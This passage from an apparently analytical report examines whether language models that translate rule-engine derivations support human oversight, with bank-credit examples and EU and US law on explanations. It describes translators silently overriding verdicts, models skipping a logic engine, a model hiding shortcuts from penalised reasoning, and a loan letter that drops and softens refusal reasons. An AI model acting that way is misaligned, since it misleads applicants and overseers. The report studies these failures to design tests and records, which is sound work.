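| 2 | step 1, and 0.56 > 0.5 | 3 | `Control(A, B)` |
| 3 | step 2 and `Owns(B, C, 0.42)` | 2 | `ControlledShares(A, B, C, 0.42)` |
| 4 | step 3, but 0.42 is less than 0.5 | 3 doesn't apply | No new fact |

A still controls B, but the derivation no longer includes `Control(A, C)`. The text should now read something like "A controls B, but B owns only 42% of C, which is not more than half, so A does not control C." If the text still describes A as controlling C, the translator isn't following the derivation. A model may write that A "effectively" controls C, as Llama 2 did when the stake was 62%, because in practice a shareholder with 42% can often get its way when the other shares are widely spread.

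The reasoner records how it derived each fact, but it records nothing when a rule doesn't apply. If the developer passes on only steps 1 to 3, the model has to determine that 0.42 is too low and infer that A doesn't control C. The model has then made the decision, even if its text is correct. To avoid this, code has to pass on the verdict "no" explicitly, together with the comparison that failed.

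A correct text after one change doesn't prove much either, since general knowledge can produce it, as with the what-if questions. The developer should therefore change the rule as well:

| Run | B's share of C | Threshold in the rules | Verdict given to the translator | What the run can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.5 | Yes | Very little, since most sources of an answer agree |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.5 | No | Whether the text follows a changed fact |
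| 3 | 0.42 | 0.4 | Yes | Whether the text follows a changed rule |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.5 | Yes, altered by hand | Whether the model overrides the verdict |

Runs 2 and 3 have the same shareholdings but opposite verdicts. A model that relies on the shareholdings and its general knowledge will give the same answer in both, so it will get one wrong. A model that reads the threshold and redoes the reasoning would pass both, and only run 4 can detect this. In that run, the developer leaves the numbers unchanged but replaces the verdict with a false one. If the model writes that A does not control C, it has replaced the reasoner's verdict with its own.

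In run 4 the model would be right to object, which makes the result hard to interpret. A translator isn't much use if it repeats an obvious error without comment, but if it silently replaces the verdict, it will someday replace a correct one. The model should probably report the verdict and add that the numbers don't seem to support it, so that a person can look into it and still see what the reasoner returned.

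A developer should repeat each run many times, because a model's text varies. Even twenty runs without an override are compatible with a true override rate of up to about 14%. The developer should also repeat the runs with the names of well-known companies and altered shareholdings, so that the derivation contradicts what the model remembers. The letters A, B and C, like the random formulas in Huang and Deng's experiments, don't call up any remembered facts that could conflict with the verdict.

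A simpler test is for the developer to replace the translator with another model or a template and give it the same derivation. A change in wording alone is what one would expect of a translator, but if the answer changes too, the translator had a part in it. A template makes the test stricter because it has no knowledge of its own. It could not have named a library from "quiet" and "wifi", as the campus assistant's model did.

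The developer can also swap the model that formalises the documents and compare the verdicts that the reasoner draws from each version. If the verdicts differ, the answer depends on the formalisation, and a person should read the original documents. Even when the verdicts agree, both models may have made the same mistake. For example, both would probably have written `Owns(A, B, 0.56)` for the shares without voting rights, because the vocabulary had no better way to express them.

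The last test is to withhold the derivation. The developer asks the model whether A controls C without giving it any facts, and it should reply that it can't tell. If it instead gives the same answer as it does with the derivation, the match between its text and the derivation is no longer good evidence that it used the derivation. The model may still have used the derivation when it was available, so failing this test doesn't prove that the model ignored it.

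In LeanSide, the model that writes the feedback receives the Lean statement and any error message but never sees the student's proof, so it can't form its own view of the mistake and present that as Lean's result. This restriction also made the feedback less helpful. Experts found that only 61 of 97 error messages about single steps explained the mistake in the way a person would, and one student spent extra time searching lecture notes to understand a message. ChatGPT, given the same problem and solution, identified the error in more helpful terms. A developer who lets the translator see the original question and documents will usually get a better explanation, but will find it harder to tell whether the explanation came from the translator or from the system that did the reasoning.

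## Does the arrangement help oversight?

Suppose a bank won't let a company guarantee a loan if it holds an indirect stake of 20% or more in the borrower. In the company-control example, A's indirect stake in C is 0.56 × 0.62, or about 35%, so the reasoner rejects A as a guarantor for C's loan. A language model then writes the letter to C.

Several people may want to check this decision. An auditor reviews a sample of last year's refusals. C's finance director appeals against this one. A credit officer has to approve each letter before it goes out. A developer debugs the rules after a sudden rise in refusals. All four oversee the system, but they have different amounts of time, and some of them may see only the letter.

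### What a derivation lets people do

If the bank has kept the rules and the facts, the auditor can rerun the decision months later without the language model, and the reasoner will multiply the same two numbers and refuse again. If B actually owned only 30% of C, the indirect stake falls to 0.56 × 0.30, or about 17%, and the refusal was wrong. Each derivation lists the facts it used, so a program can also find every other decision that relied on the wrong figure.

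A language model that decides alone gives overseers much less to check. It may give a different answer when asked again, and Barez and colleagues warn that its written reasoning may not be what led to its first answer.

People can also read the rules and correct them. If the bank decides that 20% is too strict, somebody changes one number and the new limit applies to every later case. In *Decision Models in Agentic Architectures*, Porcelli (2026) recommends putting decision rules in a standard notation, DMN, next to the language model, so that business leaders own the logic and engineers look after the architecture.

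Finally, the bank can test each component alone, by running the rules on invented companies and giving the translator invented derivations. When a single model does everything, it is hard to tell whether a wrong letter came from misreading a filing, bad arithmetic or careless wording. But the rules and the translator could both pass their tests while the model that reads the filings records non-voting shares as ordinary ones.

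### Four proposals

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the fullest argument for explicit reasoning. Its example is Cyc, a decades-old project in which people write common-sense knowledge by hand as logical statements and an inference engine draws conclusions from them. The paper lists 16 abilities that a trustworthy general AI needs, beginning with explanation. A user should be able to keep asking "Why is that?" until the answers reach first principles and given facts, and every piece of knowledge used in the answers should have a known source. Lenat and Marcus admit this is a higher standard than people usually set for each other.

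The list also includes the ability to revise earlier answers when new information arrives and, in critical uses, to tell the people who received those answers. For the bank, this would mean writing to every company whose refusal depended on the wrong shareholding.

Lenat and Marcus also warn that a logic that can express anything English can makes the inference engine run much too slowly, so most systems use something simpler, such as a knowledge graph. They report that Cyc overcame this and reasons in a very expressive logic in real time. But *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc as closed and proprietary, and its reception outside Cycorp, the company behind it, as lukewarm. That paper keeps the 16 requirements, adds two, and proposes to meet them with s(CASP), the reasoner in the restaurant adviser AutoConcierge,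 instead of Cyc.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out a family of approaches that require more than an explanation. They have three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification. Above certain levels of risk or capability, developers themselves would have to demonstrate safety, as builders of critical infrastructure do. Britain's research agency ARIA has since funded similar work under the name Safeguarded AI.

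Verification has improved greatly since then, at least in mathematics, where AI systems now write long proofs that Lean accepts. The world model looks harder to get right. Mathematicians can define an even number exactly, but nobody has an exact description of how patients respond to a drug. This is the formalisation problem again with higher stakes, because a proof based on a wrong description would be valid but would not protect anyone.

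In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but wouldn't pursue goals in the world. One part would produce theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Its builders could keep it from developing goals by training it on a fixed objective that doesn't depend on interaction with the real world, or by restricting it to hypothetical questions. One use they propose is helping researchers safely build still more capable AI, a job they consider particularly dangerous to give to agents.

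Bengio founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea. If it works, people could examine the theories behind an answer. But a learned model would have written those theories, so there would be no person to ask why they are there, as there is for the bank's 20% rule.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed splitting a language model in two. One model, nicknamed the shoggoth after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, does the reasoning. A second model, the face, writes the reply to the user. A paraphraser rewords the reasoning before it reaches the face, to remove any message hidden in the choice of words. Training rewards only the face, not the shoggoth, for making a good impression.

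The Google training run described earlier supports the idea behind this proposal, because the model mentioned fewer of its shortcuts after a penalty reached its written reasoning. Paraphrasing can also be used as a test. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) rewords a model's reasoning without changing its meaning. If the reasoning then stops working, the original wording contained information that a reader couldn't see.

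Abram Demski, who discussed the idea with Kokotajlo online, doubted that leaving the reasoning untrained would do much good. He argued that large AI companies have a strong financial incentive to do little about worrying results, even if the reasoning reveals them. He held this view with "very low confidence" and later pointed readers to an updated version. The objection applies to derivations too, since a bank that profits from a bad rule can leave it in place after an auditor finds it.

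Kokotajlo's design differs from the other systems in this report because its reasoner is a language model and leaves no derivation. But Kokotajlo is unusually frank that the translator, called the face, exists to make a good impression, so an overseer should read the reasoning rather than rely on the reply. The same advice would suit the bank if people can read its derivations.

### Derivations that nobody reads

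Many derivations, such as those in HOLogicBench, are too long for overseers to read, and a credit officer with 50 letters to approve won't read 50 derivations. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano make a similar point in *Symbols and Neurons*, their July 2026 review of symbolic methods for explaining neural networks. A decision tree ten levels deep is transparent in principle but can still overwhelm a layperson. If overseers read only the letter, the derivation doesn't help them.

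An obvious reply is to shorten the derivation with code. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) tested two ways to do this. Its example is a small answer set program in which a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water and has a head larger than its leaves. A flower needs water if it grows in water or in mud.

Suppose the program only has to deal with three flowers, all of them spiky. Removal drops the spiky leaves from the explanation because they don't help to tell these flowers apart. Clustering merges "grows in water" and "grows in mud" into "grows in water or mud", since both lead to the same result. The simplification has to satisfy this condition for every case `F` in the chosen set:

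`m(AS(P ∪ F)) = AS(m(P) ∪ m(F))`

Here `P` is the program, `AS` gives its solutions and `m` is the simplification. Solving the full problem and then simplifying the solutions must give the same result as simplifying first and then solving.

The guarantee covers only the chosen cases. A fourth flower without spiky leaves could satisfy the shortened rule and still have no scent. The same problem could easily arise at a bank whose rules count only voting shares. If every share so far had carried a vote, simplifying the rules would remove that condition from the explanations. The explanation for the first company with non-voting shares would then omit the one condition that mattered, unless somebody had added the new case and simplified again.

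Saribatur and colleagues tested the shortened explanations on people recruited online. Each participant learned about flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each kind, they saw two examples with an explanation and then classified six new specimens without one. One group got full explanations, and the other three got explanations shortened by clustering, by removal or by both. The paper reports 99 participants, though the group sizes (19, 19, 15 and 44) add up to 97.

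People who saw clustered explanations, with or without removal, classified the new specimens more accurately than those who saw full explanations. Those who saw explanations with both changes also answered faster than those who saw full explanations or clustering alone. Removal alone did not significantly improve accuracy. The overall effect on accuracy was barely significant (p = 0.049), so the result needs to be replicated. The participants were also learning a correct rule, which is easier than noticing that a rule is wrong.

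The experiment still suggests that grouping details can help more than deleting them. This is encouraging for complete renderings, because a grouped term such as "water or mud" keeps the reason in the explanation, whereas deleting a detail such as "spiky" loses it. Ordinary code produced all these explanations, so a developer could apply the same simplification before passing anything to a language model.

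Another way to save reading time is to hide the steps a particular reader already knows. *In the Heart of the Beholder* (Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) tested this with proofs in description logic, a family of logics for defining categories and their relations. The 95 participants in the analysis each studied two proofs in made-up domains, one about magical artefacts and one about science fiction. Before one proof, they watched a video explaining the background to about half its steps. The steps began hidden, and participants clicked to open the ones they needed.

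Borgwardt and colleagues expected the video to reduce clicks, time and perceived difficulty, but it had no significant effect on any of them. Interviews with seven more participants, all with some knowledge of logic, point to problems with the test, so the result may not mean that background knowledge matters less than people think. Some of those who had watched the video opened the whole proof anyway because they doubted what they had learned. The instructions also conflicted, since participants had to study the proof but click only when necessary.

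The most useful finding for anyone designing such a test, though accidental, was that participants could pass without looking at the proof. They had to fill at least three of five gaps in a text about the proof, and they could do this just by following the language. A bank that quizzed its credit officers on their letters could make the same mistake, because officers who read English well could score highly without opening the derivations.

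### Trust that the text has not earned

Fluent prose can make a weak decision look well founded. In the earlier tests of an optimisation system, experts gave high marks to explanations that contained an impact rating and motives the solver had never produced. Someone who likes an explanation has less reason to check the derivation, so errors in the explanation or the derivation may go unnoticed.

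Showing overseers the derivation itself can also cause trouble. Stan and colleagues cite experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) with 3,800 participants. People who could see how a model worked were worse at detecting and correcting its large mistakes than people who couldn't. Information overload seems to have been one cause. The models made predictions from numbers and came with no prose explanation, so this is indirect evidence about translators. But it undermines the assumption that an overseer with more to look at will catch more.

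One reply is that explanations don't have to raise confidence. In the experiment with flowers and cacti, shortening the explanations had no significant effect on how sure people were, even where it made their answers more accurate. Their confidence averaged 80 out of 100 when they were right and 69 when they were wrong. Saribatur and colleagues take this to mean that people could reliably judge their own accuracy. It looks less reassuring for the bank, because an officer who is 69% sure of a wrong answer will probably approve the letter.

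These explanations were also plain lists of conditions, and none of the experiments compared a list with a language model's version of it. A bank would need that comparison before switching from one to the other, and could run it fairly cheaply. Two groups of officers would review the same decisions, some with errors planted in the facts. One group would get the template text and the other the language model's fluent letter. If the second group approved more of the decisions with planted errors, the fluency would be doing harm.

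The review by Stan and colleagues suggests that such tests are rare. It covers 273 studies published between January 2017 and June 2025. About 29% extracted rules or other symbolic descriptions from a trained neural network, 26% built symbolic knowledge into the network's training, and 45% combined neural and symbolic parts in the working system. The review doesn't count how many studies measured faithfulness. It reports that evaluation methods varied widely and that few studies had human participants, and it recommends reporting faithfulness alongside accuracy.

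This gap is surprising in a field whose purpose is explanation, and it limits what anyone can conclude about oversight, because a paper that reports only accuracy can't show whether the explanations helped a person find a wrong answer. Stan and colleagues suggest countering misplaced trust by drawing the reader's attention to unusual cases. For example, the bank's letter could open with a notice, printed by code, that all of A's shares in B are of a type the rules have never been applied to.

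### Who wrote the rules and the facts?

A derivation can clearly show the rules behind a decision even when nobody defends those rules. A consultant may have set the 20% limit years ago without giving a reason, or a language model may have drafted it and a busy manager approved it. There may also be nobody who vouches for the facts if a model extracted them from filings. C's finance director would then get a faithful account of the decision, but no one would take responsibility for it.

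Stan and colleagues describe a subtler difficulty with inspecting rules. A bank may forbid the use of postcodes in lending to avoid discriminating against certain neighbourhoods. Anyone can read that rule and confirm it is in force. But a model that scores applicants can infer much of the same information from property values and the types of local business. If the reasoner receives that score as a fact, its decisions may still discriminate even though postcodes appear nowhere in the derivation.

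Proponents can reply that an explicit system at least has a place to record sources. *Auditable by Construction* (Lunyakin, 2026) tested how much this helps, using 145 questions about companies' financial filings. It compared retrieving evidence from a graph, which linked every piece of evidence to a company, a filing and a page, with forms of keyword search. A language model wrote the answers, so the study did not test a system in which a separate reasoner decides them.

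The graph made sources easier to trace. It scored 0.515 out of 1 for citing the right ones, 0.052 higher than the standard keyword method. None of the 426 pieces of evidence it selected concerned the wrong company, compared with 17% to 20% for the two keyword methods. But its answers were no more accurate than those of the other methods that looked up evidence. All of these methods got 10% to 12% of answers right, while the model without any evidence got 4%.

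An auditor could therefore have traced the evidence more easily even though roughly nine in ten answers were not correct. Lunyakin concludes that auditability justifies the cost of the graph, which seems fair, but the bank shouldn't count good records as evidence of good decisions. It should record who wrote each rule, who approved it and which model or person supplied each fact, and then have someone compare a sample of the facts with the original documents.

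### Narrow rules and general models

The hardest objection to answer is that the arrangement would make only a small share of decisions easier to oversee and do little about the rest. Systems with explicit rules work in small, formalised areas, while general language models now handle a huge range of work for which no one has written rules. Cyc was an attempt to write down enough knowledge for everything. Moxia needed thousands of routes for just one collection of competition problems. Stan and colleagues add that rules need upkeep, and that some early expert systems failed because their rules didn't cover unusual cases.

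The best reply is that the 1% can matter a great deal. A single decision about credit, benefits or drug doses can do serious harm, and institutions often already have written rules for these decisions. A company can let a general model draft its emails and still require a reasoner for loans.

The arrangement helps oversight only if the language model can't skip the reasoner. The language model on the Raspberry Pi often skipped the logic engine when it had to call the engine itself. If loan decisions have to go through the rules, code should send them there.

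Partial coverage can also hide decisions. The bank might publish its rule about guarantors but let a general model decide which applicants reach that stage. The bank could then give a valid derivation for every refusal under the rule, but not for the model's earlier rejections. The tests that change one component at a time can reveal the model's hidden decisions, but only if someone applies them to the whole process, not just the part with rules.

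### Which oversight tasks benefit?

Audit benefits most from the arrangement because auditors have time, work on samples and can use the derivation directly, so the quality of the letter hardly matters. Audit depends mainly on good records. Stan and colleagues recommend logging the version of the knowledge base, the constraints in force and any exceptions that were active when the system decided. Without these, a replay a year later might use a changed rule and reach a different answer for no visible reason.

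The records should also cover what the system left out. The system Lunyakin describes logs the evidence it selected and the candidates it rejected while searching the graph, but it keeps only a count of the evidence that qualified and didn't fit within the length limit. An auditor who suspects that a missing document would have changed the answer can't tell from the log whether the system ever considered it.

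Such explanations also help with debugging, their original use, which goes back to MYCIN. Borgwardt and colleagues describe interviews with 18 regular users of Protégé, an editor for the kind of knowledge base that description logics work on. The users had to repair a knowledge base from which an expected conclusion didn't follow, for example that a certain pizza is spicy. One tool suggested statements that would make the conclusion follow, and another displayed a counterexample, a situation in which everything in the knowledge base is true but the conclusion is false.

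Sixteen of the 18 users preferred having the suggestions to having no help, and 15 preferred having the counterexamples. Between the two tools, ten favoured the suggestions and six the counterexamples. These preferences don't show that either tool made people faster or more accurate, but the users work with such systems regularly and could see whether a repair succeeded. They also didn't need a translator. A language model is most useful to a developer for finding the right part of a long derivation, which the developer can then read in its original form.

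An explanation helps with appeals if it gives the person affected the facts and rules behind the decision. To appeal, C's finance director needs the two shareholdings, the 20% limit and the way the bank combined them. From these, the director can calculate that A would be acceptable if B held less than about 36% of C, because 0.56 × 0.357 is 0.20. The director can also check whether the figures are right, and may be able to do this better than the bank. Someone at the bank also needs the authority to correct a fact or make an exception to a rule. Otherwise the director learns the reason for the decision but can't get it changed.

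Many people who appeal a decision want to know why something did not follow, such as their eligibility for a loan, and the evidence on explaining this is weak. Borgwardt and colleagues gave 63 computer science students small sets of statements and asked which conclusions followed. For example, a list of a Margherita's vegetarian ingredients doesn't prove that the pizza is vegetarian, because it could have other ingredients. Students with no explanation averaged 21.2 out of 24, those with counterexamples 21.5, and those with suggested additions to the statements 20.8. These differences could easily be due to chance, but the tasks were too easy to reveal much, and the researchers had planned for 158 participants. People appealing a refusal are also less likely than computer science students to know any logic.

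The arrangement helps live supervision least. The credit officer has a minute or two for each letter, sees mostly text that reads well and approves nearly all of it. The derivation is available, but opening it every time would defeat the purpose of automating the work. Models may also emphasize the wrong steps, as in the drone messages that gave the warning level without the cause. The officer would do better with a short display, printed by code, that shows the verdict, the two or three facts it depends on and a flag for anything unusual, with the letter underneath.

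The bank can also test whether this supervision works by slipping a few letters with known errors into each week's batch and counting how many the officer catches. It would stop the rest before they reach a customer. If the officer approves most of them, the bank should spend that effort on audits instead.

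## What does the law require the explanation to say?

Courts and regulators have had to determine who made an automated refusal and whether the stated reason is the real one. In the European Union, they do this mostly under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR protects people, not companies, so a person whose loan application fails can use it to challenge the refusal, but company C couldn't use it against the bank.

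### When is a score already the decision?

SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

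Article 22 of the GDPR restricts only decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect a person legally or in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court in the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

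The CJEU was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score. The lender might have to, but it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so the applicant wouldn't get an explanation from either of them.

Article 22 forbids decisions of this kind unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to give their own view, contest the decision and have a human step in.

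The technical tests described earlier locate a decision by changing one component and running the system again. The CJEU instead looked at how lenders behave, which an outsider can establish without access to any code. A rule engine makes such reliance very easy to prove. Suppose a bank uses this rule:

`Score(x, s), s < 600 → Refuse(x)`

The bank refuses every applicant with a score below 600. A text could faithfully report that 540 is less than 600, but the applicant will want to know how the score was calculated, and the bank's derivation doesn't include that. Under the CJEU's reasoning, the agency that produced the score would owe the applicant that explanation.

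The judgment is harder to apply when a person reviews the score before the lender refuses, because it sets no percentage for how often the lender has to follow the score for the judgment to apply. A credit officer who approves nearly every refusal letter probably adds little to the decision, unlike one who regularly overturns refusals.

### Why a formula is not enough

In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman called CK a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit too weak. Yet the information the agency later gave her included a score that indicated very good credit. The agency added that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting".

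One Austrian court ruled that this didn't explain the score, and a second court had to decide what else the agency must tell CK. The court's expert said the agency should disclose the personal data used, the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the information.

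The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) set a different standard. A person can require a concise, easily understood explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. They must be able to tell which of their data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. A company can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse.

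The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be sound. A plausible account of how lenders usually judge credit wouldn't be enough, even if everything in it were true. The completeness requirement is looser, since the explanation must contain the relevant information but can't just reproduce the whole derivation. A bank that sent applicants Vadalog's "Since …, then …" sentences for a long derivation could therefore fail to meet it, so there is a legitimate use for a translator or a well-designed template.

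Somebody still has to decide what is relevant, and the judgment helps with this. The main purpose of the explanation is to let people express their view and contest the decision, so the explanation should include any reason they would need to do so.

The CJEU also suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. A reasoner can compute this by rerunning the case with changed data.

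The Austrian court had asked whether people must receive enough information to check that the explanation is true. The CJEU's answer includes no such requirement, which is a weakness for anyone who suspects that the stated reason isn't the real one. But the agency must explain why the actual result differed from the one it gave CK. If it considers part of the explanation a trade secret, it must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much CK may see. National law can't bar access whenever a trade secret is involved.

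### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation. In the version the European Commission publishes with the July 2026 amendments, the right applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person must consider the effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

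Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers some cases that Article 22 of the GDPR misses. The decision doesn't have to be solely automated, so a bank couldn't avoid Article 86 by having an officer make the final choice. The person affected can also learn what the system contributed to the decision, which is close to learning which component decided.

Article 86 is of little use for now. In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because technical standards were late. Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives the amended dates. Article 86 applies from the general date of 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify the systems it refers to as high-risk start on 2 December 2027. The Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL lists credit scoring among those systems.

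The Commission had explained the effect of such a delay in slides that appear in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025). Until the classification rules apply, no system counts as high-risk, so Article 86 can formally be in force without applying to any organisation. The delay doesn't affect the GDPR rights, because the European Union's amended AI Act leaves the GDPR's rules on automated decisions unchanged.

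Even after 2027, Article 86 will apply only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An essay published by AlgoSoc before the Act's adoption called Article 86's added value questionable if the GDPR already contains a right to an explanation, but argued that it could still be useful. The CJEU has since confirmed that the GDPR does contain such a right. Article 86 is most likely to be useful for decisions in which a person has a genuine say.

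The other limit is the Act's definition of an AI system, which, according to a recital, excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A bank's hand-written rule engine might therefore fall outside the Act, while a model that scores applicants would not. It would be odd if people had fewer rights when a bank used the more transparent component, though the GDPR doesn't distinguish between the two.

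### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require American lenders to disclose their principal reasons for refusing credit. Under the official interpretation published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), these reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. Lenders don't have to describe how or why a factor counted against someone.

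An appendix to the regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces in a version checked in August 2026, allows lenders to use a form that lists common reasons. But they can't just tick the closest reason if it isn't the factor they used. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". The second phrase is broader and arguably not false, but it could lead the applicant to collect references that the lender would ignore.

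A translator can easily replace a precise term with a more general one, because the general term often makes the sentence read better.

On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including some on these duties. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists a 2022 circular on refusals based on complex algorithms, and PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists a 2023 circular on the sample forms. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) points out that the CFPB didn't question the content of any of the documents in its withdrawal notice. The bureau left open whether it would reinstate some of them, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025).

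Lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons when a model is involved, because that duty comes from the Act and the regulation, not from the withdrawn circulars. They have lost an official statement of how the duty applies to complex models, and the withdrawal may also indicate how willing the bureau is to enforce it.

### The loan letter

Suppose Marta applies for a personal loan. She earns 3,000 a month, and the new loan would bring her monthly repayments to 1,350. The bank's rule engine checks two conditions and refuses the loan if either one is not met.

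| Condition | Marta's case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At most one missed payment in the past 12 months | 3 missed payments | Refuse |
| Repayments of at most 40% of income | 1,350 / 3,000 = 45% | Refuse |

The engine passes both reasons to a language model, which writes: "We are unable to approve your loan at this time because your recent credit history falls slightly short of our criteria." The letter leaves out the second reason and softens the first.

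Marta will probably wait until the missed payments are more than a year old and apply again. The bank will refuse her again, because her repayments would still be 45% of her income. If the letter had given the second reason and the limit, she could have asked for a smaller loan that kept her repayments to 1,200. One of the missed payments may also be an error, but she can't tell from "recent credit history" what to look for.

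In the United States, the letter probably breaches the duty to give the principal reasons. Each condition was enough to refuse the loan, so the bank would struggle to argue that only one of them was principal. Two reasons are also not too many for an applicant to use. The phrase "recent credit history" probably breaches the duty to be specific and accurate too, for the same reason as "insufficient credit references". The word "slightly" is misleading, since Marta missed three payments and the limit is one, but it may not be a breach in itself, because the bank doesn't have to explain how much a factor counted.

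If Marta lives in the EU and the engine's result went straight into the letter, the refusal counts as solely automated. The bank then needs one of the three grounds in Article 22 and must let her reach a person who can reconsider the case.

The letter doesn't necessarily breach her right to an explanation, because under the GDPR she has to ask for one. But if she asks and the bank sends the same sentence again, its answer almost certainly falls short of what the law requires. She couldn't tell from it that the bank had used her income and repayments, or that correcting the missed payments wouldn't have changed the result.

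Article 86 gives her no right to an explanation before December 2027. After that, it could help her if a loan officer had really made the decision, using a high-risk system. The bank would then have to give her the main elements of the decision, and the repayment limit is clearly one of them.

### Which record would show the breach?

The letter reads well and is consistent with the refusal, so Marta has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. CK had a clue because her good score contradicted the refusal. In Marta's case, somebody has to compare the letter with the bank's own records.

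The most important record is the derivation, including both conditions, the facts behind them and the version of the rules in force that day. Comparing it with the exact text of the letter makes the omission obvious. Rerunning the engine with no missed payments would confirm that the second reason was enough on its own.

The bank should also keep the input that the language model received, so that it knows what to repair. If the input contains both reasons, the model dropped one. If it contains only one, the code that prepared the input is at fault. Marta has the same rights in either case.

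Some rule engines stop at the first condition that fails. Marta's log would then contain only the missed payments, and a letter that gave just that reason would accurately report what the engine had checked. But she would be refused again a year later. A bank that wants its letters to be useful should therefore have the engine check every condition, even though one failure is enough for a refusal.

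Regulation B's duty to keep records covers even withdrawn applications, according to the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*. A bank that stored only the application and the letter would have trouble proving that its stated reasons were accurate. If code printed the reasons and limits in the letter, the bank would avoid most of the risk.
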